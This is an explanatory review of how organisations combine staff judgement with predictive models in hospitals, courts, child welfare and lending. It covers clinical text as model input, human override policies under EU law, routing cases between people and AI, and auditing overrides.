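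Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud (2026), in *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes*, illustrate the problem with a trial that assigned treatments for chronic back pain to 630 patients. The patients first received either a drug or enhanced self-care, then one of two further therapies three months later. The trial recorded age, depression and opioid use, but not what a physician would have recommended. Laurendeau and colleagues therefore imagined having records of another 1,000 patients whose physicians had chosen treatments freely.

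Even with good estimates, a hospital may be unable to use such a rule. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) argues that overruling a doctor or patient is often impossible or unethical. It proposes learning instead from whether people followed their assigned treatment, which also reveals something about hidden differences between them. Compliance is a less direct signal of what the doctor noticed, but an organisation can record it without forcing anyone to act against their judgement.

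### Cases on which experts agree

Sometimes an organisation wants a model to learn what experts care about as well as what they know. Allegheny County's screeners, for example, worry about more than the removals their tool predicts. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) proposes training the model on the experts' decisions where the experts agree, and on the recorded outcomes elsewhere.

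Usually only one screener handles each report, so the researchers have to infer whether screeners would agree. They train one model to predict screeners' decisions from the recorded inputs. If it predicts with at least 95% confidence that a screener would investigate a certain kind of report, that suggests screeners agree, but it might also mean that a single night-shift screener handles all such reports. The researchers therefore check how much the prediction would change if they gave each screener's past decisions slightly more weight, and keep only the cases where it doesn't depend on one or two people. In those cases, they replace the outcome with the screener's decision in the data used to train the final model.

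De-Arteaga and colleagues used hotline data from the county and found reports that screeners treated as high-risk but that a model trained on removals did not. Their method made the model significantly more precise on these cases. The method can also help with selective labels, because when screeners always close a certain kind of report, their agreement is some evidence about the missing outcomes.

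That evidence is only as good as the experts' judgement, as the researchers showed using simulated triage staff and real vital signs from an emergency department. When the staff judged most types of patient accurately but one type badly, the combined model ranked a patient who needed priority above one who didn't about 86% of the time, compared with 80% for a model trained on hospital admissions alone. The figure was still 82% when half of the staff turned away every woman, but it fell to 60% when all of them did, because the method treated their shared prejudice as expertise. Comparing how often the old and new models select people from each group can help detect this problem, but a change may also mean that the new model has corrected an unfair target.

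The method doesn't capture private information, as De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge. If a decision depends on what the caller said, nobody can predict it from the records with 95% confidence. Private information made little difference in the cases that meet that threshold, so the model learns the experts' shared way of reading the recorded facts but nothing about the call.

### When people know how their answers will be used

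A weight fitted to past judgements may stop being accurate once people know the model uses their judgements. A doctor who wants a scan can tick the judgement box on the Wells score and add 3 points. A surgeon who wants 20 extra minutes in the operating theatre, and knows the model gives adjustments a weight of 0.8, can report 25.

Exaggeration does little harm if all surgeons exaggerate by the same proportion, because the hospital can refit the model with a smaller weight on their estimates. If only some exaggerate, a single weight gives the honest surgeons too little influence and the others too much. A separate weight for each surgeon would help, but a surgeon who performs an operation ten times a year provides little data for estimating one. A screener who finds investigations a burden could understate the risk only in the cases that look like the most work, which would be harder to correct.

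People may also stop thinking carefully about a question if their answer no longer decides anything. Laurendeau and colleagues argue that someone who can't enforce a choice has little reason to state it or even reflect on it, and that being contradicted repeatedly may make their answers even less reliable. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment put less effort into assessing applications when they had a more accurate AI, even though they made the final decision. Skill might also decline, since a doctor who only enters a judgement in a box gets less practice at following it through to its consequences.

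*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trade-off between autonomy and performance, because a fully automatic system is convenient but may do worse if it discards human input. Laurendeau and colleagues suggest a compromise for treatments that involve a series of decisions. The doctor decides at first, and the algorithm takes over when that becomes better for the patient, using the doctor's earlier choices as evidence. The switch can come at a different time for each patient, or never. As long as the doctor's choices take effect, the doctor has a reason to make them carefully. In theory, the best rule of this kind does at least as well as either the doctor alone or an algorithm that uses only the recorded facts. But after the switch, the algorithm gets no new judgements from the doctor, so it can miss things the doctor would have noticed.

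The weight can also go out of date even if nobody changes their behaviour. Suppose the hospital starts feeding reports of earlier operations into its algorithm. The forecast then accounts for much of the scar tissue. If a surgeon still adds 15 minutes for it, the model, using the old weight of 0.8, would add 12 minutes that it had already counted. The indistinguishability framework has the same weakness, because Alur and colleagues assume that future cases resemble past ones.

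Selective labels can bias the model from the start. Suppose a court records whether the judge is worried about each defendant. The judge is worried about 100 people with low risk scores and detains 80 of them, 40 of whom would have committed misconduct if released. The judge releases the other 20 because a relative has promised to supervise them, and 2 commit misconduct. The recorded misconduct rate among released defendants who worried the judge is therefore 10%. If the rate among the other low-score defendants is also 10%, the model will learn to give the judge's worry no weight, although 42 of the 100 would have committed misconduct.

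The court could avoid this mistake by recording the relative's promise too. A hospital predicting the length of operations doesn't have this problem as long as the surgeon's forecast doesn't determine who has surgery, because the hospital can compare the forecast with the actual length of every operation performed.

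## Can the underlying facts be recorded so that the model sees them too?

When a doctor ticks the judgement box on the Wells score, the predictive model gets the doctor's conclusion but not the reasons for it. The doctor could instead write that the patient was grey, sweating and stopped twice for breath, and a language model could turn that sentence into an input. A child-welfare agency could do the same with the recording of a hotline call. The predictive model could then use much of the information that only people had before.

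Medical records already contain plenty of such material. Seinen, Kors and colleagues (2025), in *Using Structured Codes and Free-Text Notes to Measure Information Complementarity*, compared the codes that Dutch family doctors entered for 1.8 million patients with the medical terms in the doctors' free-text notes. Only 13% of the terms in the notes had a close match among the patient's codes, while 42% of the codes had a close match in the notes. Notes from visits for depression contained about 12 terms for each coded item, compared with about one for diabetes. But these figures give trivial and vital terms equal weight, so they don't show how much the notes would improve a forecast.

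### From a note to a number

The simplest way to use written notes in a model is to count their words. Konieczka, Żukowska-Karolak and Kłosiewicz (2026), in *Initial Emergency Department Triage Narratives for Predicting Hospital Admission*, did this at a hospital in Poznań, Poland. Their program reduced "ból w klatce" (pain in the chest) to "bol", "klatce" and the pair "bol klatce", and a regression gave each a weight. The method ignores negation, so a note ruling out chest pain can look much like one reporting it.

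Language models handle context better. They can convert each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. A regression can use these numbers, but people can't easily interpret them.

Another way is to ask a language model questions about the text. Anderson, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Paging Dr. GPT*, did this with the discharge notes of 14,011 heart patients who had been in intensive care and left hospital alive. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024:

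1. A program puts the full text of one patient's discharge note into a prompt.
2. The prompt asks for three ratings from 1 to 100: the patient's risk of death, risk of readmission and overall health.
3. The prompt also sets a fixed format for the answers, so that a program can read them. Suppose they are 60, 50 and 30.
4. These three numbers join 70 others from the patient's record, such as age and test results, in an ordinary regression.
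5. Fitting the regression to 70% of the patients sets the weight on each number, and the other 30% provide the test.

The ratings don't have to be accurate probabilities. The model gave more than 99% of patients one of only eight values for their risk of death, but these values were still informative.

The usual measure of such forecasts is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome gets a higher predicted risk than one who doesn't. Random guessing would give an AUC of 50%. Adding the three ratings raised the AUC for death within a year from 82.9% to 88.6%. Among the 2.5% of patients with the highest predicted risk, the share who died within a year rose from 58% to 78%.

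Anderson and colleagues then read the notes of the patients whose predicted risk had risen most. They found discussions of stopping treatment, palliative care and refusals of invasive procedures. In these cases the notes had given the model information about a decision, and the doctors already knew how ill the patient was.

An agency can also use a language model to extract specific facts from case narratives. *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification* (2026) examines whether a small, locally run model can identify which type of drug a child-welfare narrative describes. A supervisor can check that answer against the text more easily than a general rating of risk.

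### How much does the text add?

Two other studies measured the value of text. *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025) used nurses' triage notes from six emergency departments in New York. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (Nath, Hong and colleagues, 2025) used about 206,000 short messages that residents of low-security correctional facilities wrote to praise or correct one another.

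| Study | Outcome | AUC without text | AUC with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nover and colleagues | Hospital admission | 87.5% | 89.4% |
| Konieczka and colleagues | Hospital admission | 76.3% | 83.5% |
| Konieczka and colleagues | Intensive care or death within seven days | 90.4% | 91.3% |
| Anderson and colleagues | Death within a year | 82.9% | 88.6% |
| Nath and colleagues | Reincarceration within three years | just above 50% | 70–72% |

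Text helped most where the other data were poor. In the correctional facilities, the facts known about residents before they entered predicted almost nothing. In Poznań, the test data included a pulse for fewer than half of the visits and a breathing rate for only 6%. The New York gain is typical of settings with better data. *Applications of natural language processing at emergency department triage*, a 2023 review, lists two earlier studies in which text raised the AUC for admission by about two percentage points.

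The gain seems to come from new facts rather than from a language model's general knowledge. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026), GPT-4o-mini received only the standard recorded facts about defendants. Its assessments did not significantly improve a prediction of reoffending that already used those facts.

The Poznań results also suggest that notes may contain more information about what a hospital will do than about how ill a patient is. The words most strongly linked to admission included "ophthalmology" and "arranged". A note that a specialist has arranged a bed predicts admission well, whatever the patient's condition. For predicting intensive care or death, the notes added little to the AUC and made no detectable difference to the value of decisions at a risk threshold of 0.5%.

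A model can depend on clinicians' judgement even without access to their notes. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) discusses an early version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its AUC was 62% for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. Excluding predictions made after staff had begun to plan treatment lowered the AUC to 47%, slightly worse than guessing. The exclusion also changes the mix of patients, so the drop doesn't measure exactly how much the model depended on clinicians. An updated version lost only about two points in a similar test. But a hospital could not use a model like the early one to replace a doctor's suspicion, because the model has little useful information without it.

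The evidence from child welfare is much weaker. In *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024) tried to predict which of 277 families would not get their children back. Their best model using standard risk assessments identified 16.7% of those families, and their best using topics from caseworkers' notes identified 35.7%. These percentages would match one family out of six and five out of 14, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

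A study of homelessness services had a similar problem. Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou (2026), in *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction*, predicted what housing 471 people would obtain. Summaries of outreach workers' notes helped language models that had no training on the task. But a model trained on past cases was right 70.2% of the time without the summaries and 68.6% with them, a difference of about one person in the test group. The notes were short and heavily redacted, and the table of recorded facts already included several taken from them, such as whether the person had refused services. The summaries reduced the average gap in accuracy between racial and gender groups, but that result is also uncertain because the study had so few people.

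Nobody seems to have published a test of whether recordings of hotline calls improve a child-welfare risk score. The nearest equivalent is *Predicting patient enrollment in a telephone-based principal care management service*, in which call transcripts improved predictions of who would join a health programme. For the courts, Jenny Hong extracted data from transcripts of parole hearings in her doctoral thesis, but she used it to explain parole decisions rather than to predict reoffending.

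Most of these studies used word counts or language models far weaker than those of late 2026, so they may understate how much text can add.

### Does the person still add anything?

Nover and colleagues came closest to testing whether people still know something useful once a model has their notes. In September and October 2024, 574 triage nurses predicted, yes or no, whether the patient would be admitted at each of 46,912 visits. The nurses were right 81.6% of the time, and the model, which had the triage notes, was right 86.7% of the time. Combining the model's prediction with the nurse's answer gave an accuracy of 86.2%.

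The method of combining the nurses' and the model's predictions was crude, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems that the nurses had nothing left to add. The combined system predicted admission only if more than half of the votes were for it. If the nurse and the model had one vote each, both had to predict admission, so the nurse could only cancel an admission that the model predicted.

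Suppose the model gives 100 patients a 40% chance of admission, and the hospital admits 40 of them. The nurses say yes for 50 patients, including 30 of those 40. The model alone predicts that all 100 will go home and is right about 60. The voting rule makes the same predictions, because the model's vote is no for every patient. But a regression that used the nurses' answers could predict admission for the 50 and discharge for the rest, and would be right about 70.

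The model's inputs also included the nurse's urgency rating and notes, so the result may mean that the nurses had already passed on most of what they knew. The outcome was also a decision by the hospital, which might not match what the patient needed.

A better study would separate what a person learns from the case itself from what any careful reader could find in the text. Family doctors treating possible urinary infections would be a good group to start with, because laboratory results avoid the selective labels problem:

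1. Researchers record each consultation and give the transcript, the patient's records and any quick test results to a current language model.
2. The doctor states the probability of infection before seeing the model's prediction.
3. A second doctor, who has never met the patient, reads the same material and also states a probability.
4. Researchers fit one forecast using the model alone, a second that adds the reader's estimate, and a third that adds the treating doctor's estimate as well.
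5. They compare the three forecasts on new patients.

If an estimate from a doctor who only reads the transcript and records improves the model's forecast, the text contains information that the model didn't use, and a better model might use it. If the treating doctor's estimate improves the forecast further, that doctor probably noticed something that the transcript and records don't contain. The researchers would need many doctors in both roles, because otherwise a difference in skill could produce the same result.

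The swap test described earlier could not detect the treating doctor's "side information", because no two transcripts are the same. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) uses this term.

### One caseworker, two records

Two records of the same case can disagree even when the same person made both. A 2022 paper, *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, compared the notes that caseworkers in Washington State wrote about child-maltreatment investigations with their ratings of the same families on a standard form, the Washington Assessment of Risk Model. The researchers could make this comparison because an earlier project, which reported in 2002, had coded the notes from 2,000 cases as numbers.

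They counted two kinds of mismatch. In one, the notes described a risk but the form was marked "No Risk". In the other, the notes explicitly described no risk but the form showed a moderate or higher one. Here are some of the results:

| Risk factor | Form shows no risk, among cases where the notes describe one | Form shows a risk, among cases where the notes describe none |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe home | 31.5% | 2.7% |
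| Economic hardship | 27.2% | not reported |
| No basic resources | 22.6% | 3.7% |
| Child's poor emotional condition | 17.8% | 8.4% |
| Child unable to protect themselves | 2.3% | 45.4% |

A model that used only the forms would have missed nearly a third of the unsafe homes that caseworkers described in their notes. But the comparison doesn't show which record was right. The caseworker may have remembered the case differently when writing the notes, or the family's situation may have changed. Both records can also be accurate. In the paper's example, a worker marks sexual abuse as high risk on the form because it happened, but describes no continuing danger in the notes because the child's caregiver has stepped in. Some mismatches may come from how the researchers coded the notes.

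Like the notes, the form was not purely factual. The caseworker rated both the overall risk and the parents' cooperation with the agency, and the cooperation rating was one of the strongest predictors of the risk rating. A caseworker who got on badly with a family could give worse ratings on both without learning anything new about the child.

### What a recording leaves out

Notes contain only what their author noticed and chose to write. Moon and colleagues point out that caseworkers use notes partly to support recommendations to the court and partly to show that they have done their job. A worker who has decided what to recommend may leave out facts that weigh against it. *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (2023) warns against using such notes in automated systems because of the notes' limitations and biases. The quality of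 notes also varies, as it did in the Colorado trial's discussion notes. In *Towards Accurate and Reliable ICU Outcome Prediction*, notes improved forecasts more in a dataset where the notes were better and more complete.

The way people write can also change quickly. In Poznań, the median triage note shrank from 124 characters in November 2025 to 55 in December, for reasons the researchers could not establish. The model still predicted admission well, with an AUC between 82% and 85% in each of the next six months. But the nurses there had no reason to influence its predictions. A call screener who knows that the word "unsupervised" raises a family's score might use it more often, or avoid it when an investigation seems pointless. Recording the whole call would make the score harder to manipulate, although callers and parents may speak less freely if they know that a computer will score their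 words.

Text and images can also bring back facts that the law keeps out of a model. An agency can delete the column for race, but a note may still reveal it through a name, a language or a neighbourhood. Photographs are harder to censor than notes. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, found that an algorithm given only defendants' mug shots accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in judges' decisions to jail people. This shows that judges respond to faces, or to something related to them, but not that faces predict misconduct. Basu, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Judging by Appearances?*, found that models using both images and text performed poorly on bail decisions and wrongly denied bail to some people with very high confidence.

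Richer inputs also don't remove the problem that an investigation can change what happens to a child. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, explain that an agency can estimate the risk without an investigation by training the model only on reports it screened out. In their notation, T is 0 for those reports and Y(0) is the outcome without an investigation, and the method relies on

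E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0].

This holds if, without an investigation, screened-out reports would be as risky as screened-in reports with the same recorded inputs. Adding the transcript to X makes that assumption more plausible, because the transcript contains many of the screener's reasons. The assumption still fails if the screener reacted to fear in the caller's voice, which the transcript doesn't record.

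An agency that asks a language model to write the prediction program should check for this mistake. When five recent models wrote such programs for child welfare without any hint about the problem, only 23% of the programs handled it properly. Telling the models how past decisions had affected outcomes fixed nearly all of them.

Some facts enter the record only because a person asked for them. In Schechtman and colleagues' study, the adviser who planned a compact timetable first had to find out that the student had trouble walking long distances. Once that is in the notes, a model can use it for every later decision about the student. But if the adviser had asked only about grades, even a perfect transcript of the meeting might not have included the student's trouble walking.

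## When should overrides be allowed, limited or removed?

Staff will always have some private information that their organisation hasn't recorded, so it has to decide when they may use it to override an algorithm. Many governments require a person to make the final decision. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, bills and other policy documents that call for people to oversee public-sector algorithms. Canada, for example, requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system.

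These policies rest partly on the idea that people notice things that models miss. An official can respond to a situation that nobody foresaw, or balance goals that the law leaves in conflict. Some of the reasons for them would still apply if officials predicted no better than a model, because many people think that a decision about someone's life should take account of that person's circumstances.

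Green objects that most research finds people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require. Requiring human oversight can therefore make a faulty tool look safe, and lets agencies and vendors blame front-line staff when the tool causes harm. Green wants agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to get public approval before using it.

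The evidence on accuracy is mixed, though much of it supports Green. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) cites a review by Hemmer and colleagues that found 53 articles comparing people alone, an algorithm alone and people with the algorithm's help. People with help did best in only 16. But a person can be a useful safeguard even when the combination doesn't do best, for instance by catching a rare failure. Green's point about blame doesn't depend on accuracy, since an agency can scapegoat staff even if their overrides are mostly right.

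### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be free to override the system's output, or not use the system, in any given case. These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and the article doesn't generally require a person to decide every case. A ban on all overrides would be hard to reconcile with the article, but staff could probably still be required to give a reason for each override.

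These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect a few days earlier postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into products (Council of the EU, *Timeline*).

An older duty has applied since 25 May 2018. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR; *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists three exceptions: the person expressly consents, the decision is necessary for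 a contract, or the law authorises it. When an exception applies, safeguards may still include a right to human intervention.

This right would offer little protection if an official could approve every score without looking. The United Kingdom's version, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*, therefore counts a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement".

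The EU may loosen Article 22 slightly. The Council of the EU's May 2026 draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), would let a company use the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision instead. Member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, but the European Parliament had not yet settled its own, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

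### Free overrides

The simplest policy is to show staff the score and let them depart from it whenever they like. They can then use any private information they have, including facts nobody thought to list, but their moods and prejudices also affect decisions. Most of the bail judges described earlier did worse with this freedom than the algorithm would have, whereas the suppliers who received a credit slider did better when they had more freedom.

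An organisation can influence how people use their discretion without restricting it, as Kentucky did with the 2011 default described earlier. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) explains how Albright measured the effect. Just before the change, about 90% of cases had a low or moderate risk score, but judges released the defendant without money bail in only 32% of them. Under the new law, a score of 13 came with a recommendation of release without money bail, but a score of 14 did not. Lenient decisions became more common just below that cutoff, while their frequency didn't change just above it. However, such a recommendation may also discourage well-founded overrides.

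### Asking for a reason or a second signature

Requiring a written reason makes people name the fact that justifies an override. An observer who knows the professor has a broken leg can do this easily, while one who vaguely dislikes the professor has to think again or invent a reason.

Virginia combines this rule with a cap. Its pretrial officers use a tool to score defendants and advise judges whether to release them. An officer who disagrees with the tool must write a short justification, and state guidelines tell officers to override no more than 15% of its recommendations. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work, 48 of them in Virginia, and found that some officers got around both rules. Some described aggravating circumstances in their reports without recording an override. One admitted changing a borderline defendant's answers about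 employment or drug use to see whether the recommendation changed. The officer sometimes kept the new answer, and the records would then show that the officer had followed the tool.

Many of the reasons officers gave had little to do with private information. Some recommended detaining people charged with rape or child sex offences because they feared public anger, or blame if the person reoffended. Others wanted to detain homeless drug users for their own safety, which the tool doesn't predict. After prosecutors made officers at one agency feel personally responsible, the agency printed a disclaimer on every report that the recommendation came from a computer. Riley's interviews support Green's worry about blame, but they can't show how often officers' overrides were right.

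A cap also doesn't make overrides better. In the earlier example, a person noticed every decisive fact but also overrode 100 other cases at random, and the person and the model together did worse than the model alone. That person overrode 14% of cases, which would be within Virginia's guideline.

Allegheny County instead requires a supervisor's approval to close a high-scoring report. Workers investigated only about two-thirds of the reports that the first version of the tool marked as mandatory, so supervisors have approved many requests to close them. The racial gap among the highest-scoring reports still shrank considerably. But the county introduced the score, the default and the approval rule together, so nobody can tell how much the approval rule contributed. A supervisor who hears only the screener's account of the call may have little basis for refusing.

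### Limiting overrides to listed facts

A hospital could let doctors override the bleeding score only for listed reasons, such as a patient's use of blood thinners, which the score leaves out. A colleague can check whether the reason applies, and the hospital can later count how often it justified the override.

In the bail study, the stronger judges' advantage of 1.7 percentage points remained when researchers allowed for the extra facts on the information sheet. Limiting judges to a list of those facts would therefore probably have removed most of that advantage, along with the larger losses caused by the weaker judges.

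A list also needs precise definitions. Riley found two officers in the same Virginia agency who disagreed about whether "employed" meant working 20 or 30 hours a week. If a listed fact comes up often, the organisation can record it and add it to the model. Lists are therefore most useful for facts like the broken leg, which are decisive but too rare for a model to learn from.

### Discretion for people with a good record

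An organisation could let only those who reliably beat the model override it, but it takes many cases to tell skill from luck. Suppose that about 16% of the defendants a judge releases commit misconduct, and that the judge's true rate is lower than the algorithm's by a gap g. To have an 80% chance of detecting this gap at the usual 5% significance level, a court needs outcomes for roughly

n = 7.84 × 0.16 × 0.84 / g²

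released defendants. The middle numbers measure how much the outcome varies by chance, and 7.84 reflects the chosen levels of certainty. The average judge in the bail study released about 150 defendants a year.

| Judge's true advantage | Released defendants needed | Years for an average judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 10,500 | 70 |
| 2 points | 2,600 | 18 |
| 3 points | 1,200 | 8 |
| 5 points | 420 | 3 |

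Real courts would need even more cases because they also have to estimate the algorithm's rate, and they might well replace the algorithm before they had enough.

Choosing the judges with the best records also means choosing some lucky ones. Suppose judges' true results are on average 2.4 points worse than the algorithm's, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, as in the bail study. One judge has released 500 defendants and appears to be 2 points better than the algorithm. After allowing for luck, the best estimate is that this judge is about as good as the algorithm, with close to a one-half chance of being worse.

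The method is more practical where cases are frequent and outcomes are known quickly. The New York triage nurses made about 80 predictions each in two months, so a hospital could collect 1,000 per nurse in roughly two years. An organisation with fewer cases could combine its staff's records to study which kinds of override work, rather than which people are good at overriding.

### Sending each case to the person or the model

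An organisation can also divide the cases. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, show how to do this from data on how accurate people are at each level of the AI's forecast. Let x be the AI's estimate of the probability that a statement is true, and assume the estimates are calibrated. Always choosing the likelier answer is then correct with probability max(x, 1 − x). V(x) is the probability that a person who sees x gets the answer right. Automation is better wherever

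max(x, 1 − x) > V(x).

Here is an invented example, with equal numbers of statements in each row:

| AI's estimate that the statement is true | AI alone is right | Person who sees the estimate is right | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 88% | AI |
| 30% | 70% | 74% | Person |
| 50% | 50% | 70% | Person |
| 70% | 70% | 74% | Person |
| 95% | 95% | 88% | AI |

The AI alone would be right 76% of the time, and people who see its estimates would be right 79% of the time. Dividing the cases between them raises accuracy to 82%. The organisation doesn't need to know why people err at the extremes, since V(x) already includes the effects of their private information, bias and effort.

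V(x) also shows whether to give people the exact estimate. Suppose the AI describes the 50% and 70% statements the same way, so that people treat both as 60% likely to be true. If V(0.6) is 71%, people do worse than they would with separate estimates, when they would average 72%. When V curves upwards like this, giving people the exact estimate is best.

Agarwal and colleagues measured V in an online experiment in which people judged whether statements were true. The best policy automated the cases where the AI was confident and gave people the rest, together with the AI's estimates. But people did about as well on those cases without the estimates, so nearly all of the benefit came from dividing the cases between people and the AI. When people had to make every decision, showing them the AI's estimate helped, and a simple three-level signal worked about as well as the exact number.

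In a second experiment, the researchers tested five policies, and each one's accuracy was within 1.6 percentage points of their prediction. This is good evidence for the method's main assumption, that a person's accuracy at a given x doesn't depend on which other cases the organisation automates or how it presents the rest. The assumption might fail over several years if staff who handle only hard cases become tired or lose practice. Estimating V also requires knowing the right answer regardless of what anyone decided, which is possible with a fact-checking database but not in a bail court.

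### Recommending only where it helps

An organisation that leaves every decision to people can still choose when to advise them. McLaughlin and Spiess study a company whose algorithm can recommend hiring an applicant, recommend rejecting them or make no recommendation. They assume that a recommendation never moves a manager towards the opposite decision. A recommendation to hire can then change the decision only for applicants the manager would otherwise have rejected, and only if the manager follows it.

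Suppose the algorithm assesses two groups of 100 applicants, each with 60 good workers. Managers alone would reject 30 bad applicants in each group, along with 10 good ones in the first group and 40 in the second. A recommendation to hire persuades them to accept half of those they would have rejected.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions without a recommendation | 80 | 50 |
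| Mistakes the recommendation corrects | 5 | 20 |
| Right decisions it spoils | 15 | 15 |
| Right decisions with the recommendation | 70 | 55 |

An algorithm trained only to predict good workers would recommend hiring in both groups, because 60% of the workers in each are good. The company does better if the algorithm makes no recommendation for the first group, where managers already use their private information well. To do this, the algorithm must be trained on data about managers' mistakes as well as workers' performance.

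McLaughlin and Spiess tested this approach in an online experiment in which each participant made 25 imaginary hiring decisions. The most successful algorithm was designed for people who accept advice only when they are unsure. Participants who used it did better than both unaided participants and the best algorithm alone. Real managers may respond to advice differently. When a company knows only how managers decide without advice, the proposed method relies on the assumption that they are more likely to follow advice where they decide badly. But the Douglas County workers explained away scores they disagreed with, which suggests that people can be both wrong and hard to persuade.

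A gentler option is to remind people what information the model lacks. In an online experiment by Holstein and colleagues, prompts about missing facts changed how people combined those facts with the model's prediction, but didn't necessarily make people more accurate. The effect varied with their experience in the field. In Balakrishnan and colleagues' experiment, demand forecasters improved when they saw a list of the algorithm's inputs. Such a list can help people avoid counting a fact twice, but they can't learn from a reminder how much a missing fact matters. An agency that uses prompts should show them in every case, so that workers don't think about the tool's limits only when they dislike its score.

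### Removing the override

Full automation removes noise and saves the cost of human review. The car-loan experiment described earlier shows that it can work well even for complicated cases. Full automation is most attractive when people add little private information or use it badly.

But an average gain can hide a rare and serious failure. Allegheny County's tool produced some wrong scores for more than a year. Workers still investigated many families whose scores were too low, either because they noticed the errors or because they gave the scores limited attention. An automatic system would have acted on every wrong score until someone fixed the fault.

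An organisation can keep some protection by automating the first decision and letting the person affected ask for a human review. A person who has been refused a loan often knows better than a loan officer why the records are misleading. But people who are ill, frightened or unfamiliar with the system may never ask, and a child can't appeal against an agency's decision to close a report.

### How an organisation can audit its overrides

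An organisation doesn't have to choose a policy from other people's studies alone. It can check its own overrides as follows:

1. Before looking at any results, write down the outcome, the cost of each kind of error and the break-even rate for overrides in each direction.
2. For every case, save the model's version, inputs, score and recommendation, along with the final decision and the reason for any override. Keep a record of inputs that staff change after seeing a score, since some overrides may be hidden there.
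3. In a random sample of cases, ask staff for their own estimate before they see the score. This can reveal private information that never leads to an override.
4. Collect outcomes for cases where staff agreed with the model as well as those where they didn't. If a decision hides the outcome and the risk is acceptable, let the model's recommendation stand in a random share of the cases that staff want to override. Otherwise, use differences between decision-makers or another of the methods described earlier.
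5. Compare overrides with the break-even rate separately for each direction and type of reason, and compare staff with the model at the same level of strictness.
6. Find out where the useful information came from. If staff are weighing recorded facts better, improve the model. If they keep noticing the same missing fact, start recording it. If they are catching faults, repair them.
7. Test any new rule on new cases, and repeat the audit whenever the model or the staff's work changes.

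Suppose a lender's officers want to refuse 400 small loans that its model would approve. The lender approves a random 200 of them anyway, and 30 borrowers default. If a default costs nine times the profit on a repaid loan, refusing saves money when the default rate is above 10%. The default rate in the sample is 15%, so the officers' refusals seem to help on average.

In 100 of the 200 cases, the officer had named a recent event, such as the loss of a major customer, and 24 of those borrowers defaulted. In the other 100, the officer gave only a general impression, and 6 borrowers defaulted. The lender should keep allowing refusals based on a recent event. Refusals based on a general impression are probably doing harm, but 100 loans are too few to be sure.

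Learning this cost the lender the profit on 100 repaid loans, because the 30 defaults wiped out the profit on 270 and the other 170 loans in the test earned the usual profit. A lender may think that worthwhile, but a hospital could not send home patients whom its doctors believed to be in danger. It could instead ask a second doctor to examine a random sample of those patients, which would show whether doctors agree but not always who is right.

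Staff also need to know how managers will use the results. If officers expect punishment for a high override rate, they may change the inputs instead, as some of Virginia's officers did. Officers have less reason to hide what they know if managers review types of override before judging individuals.
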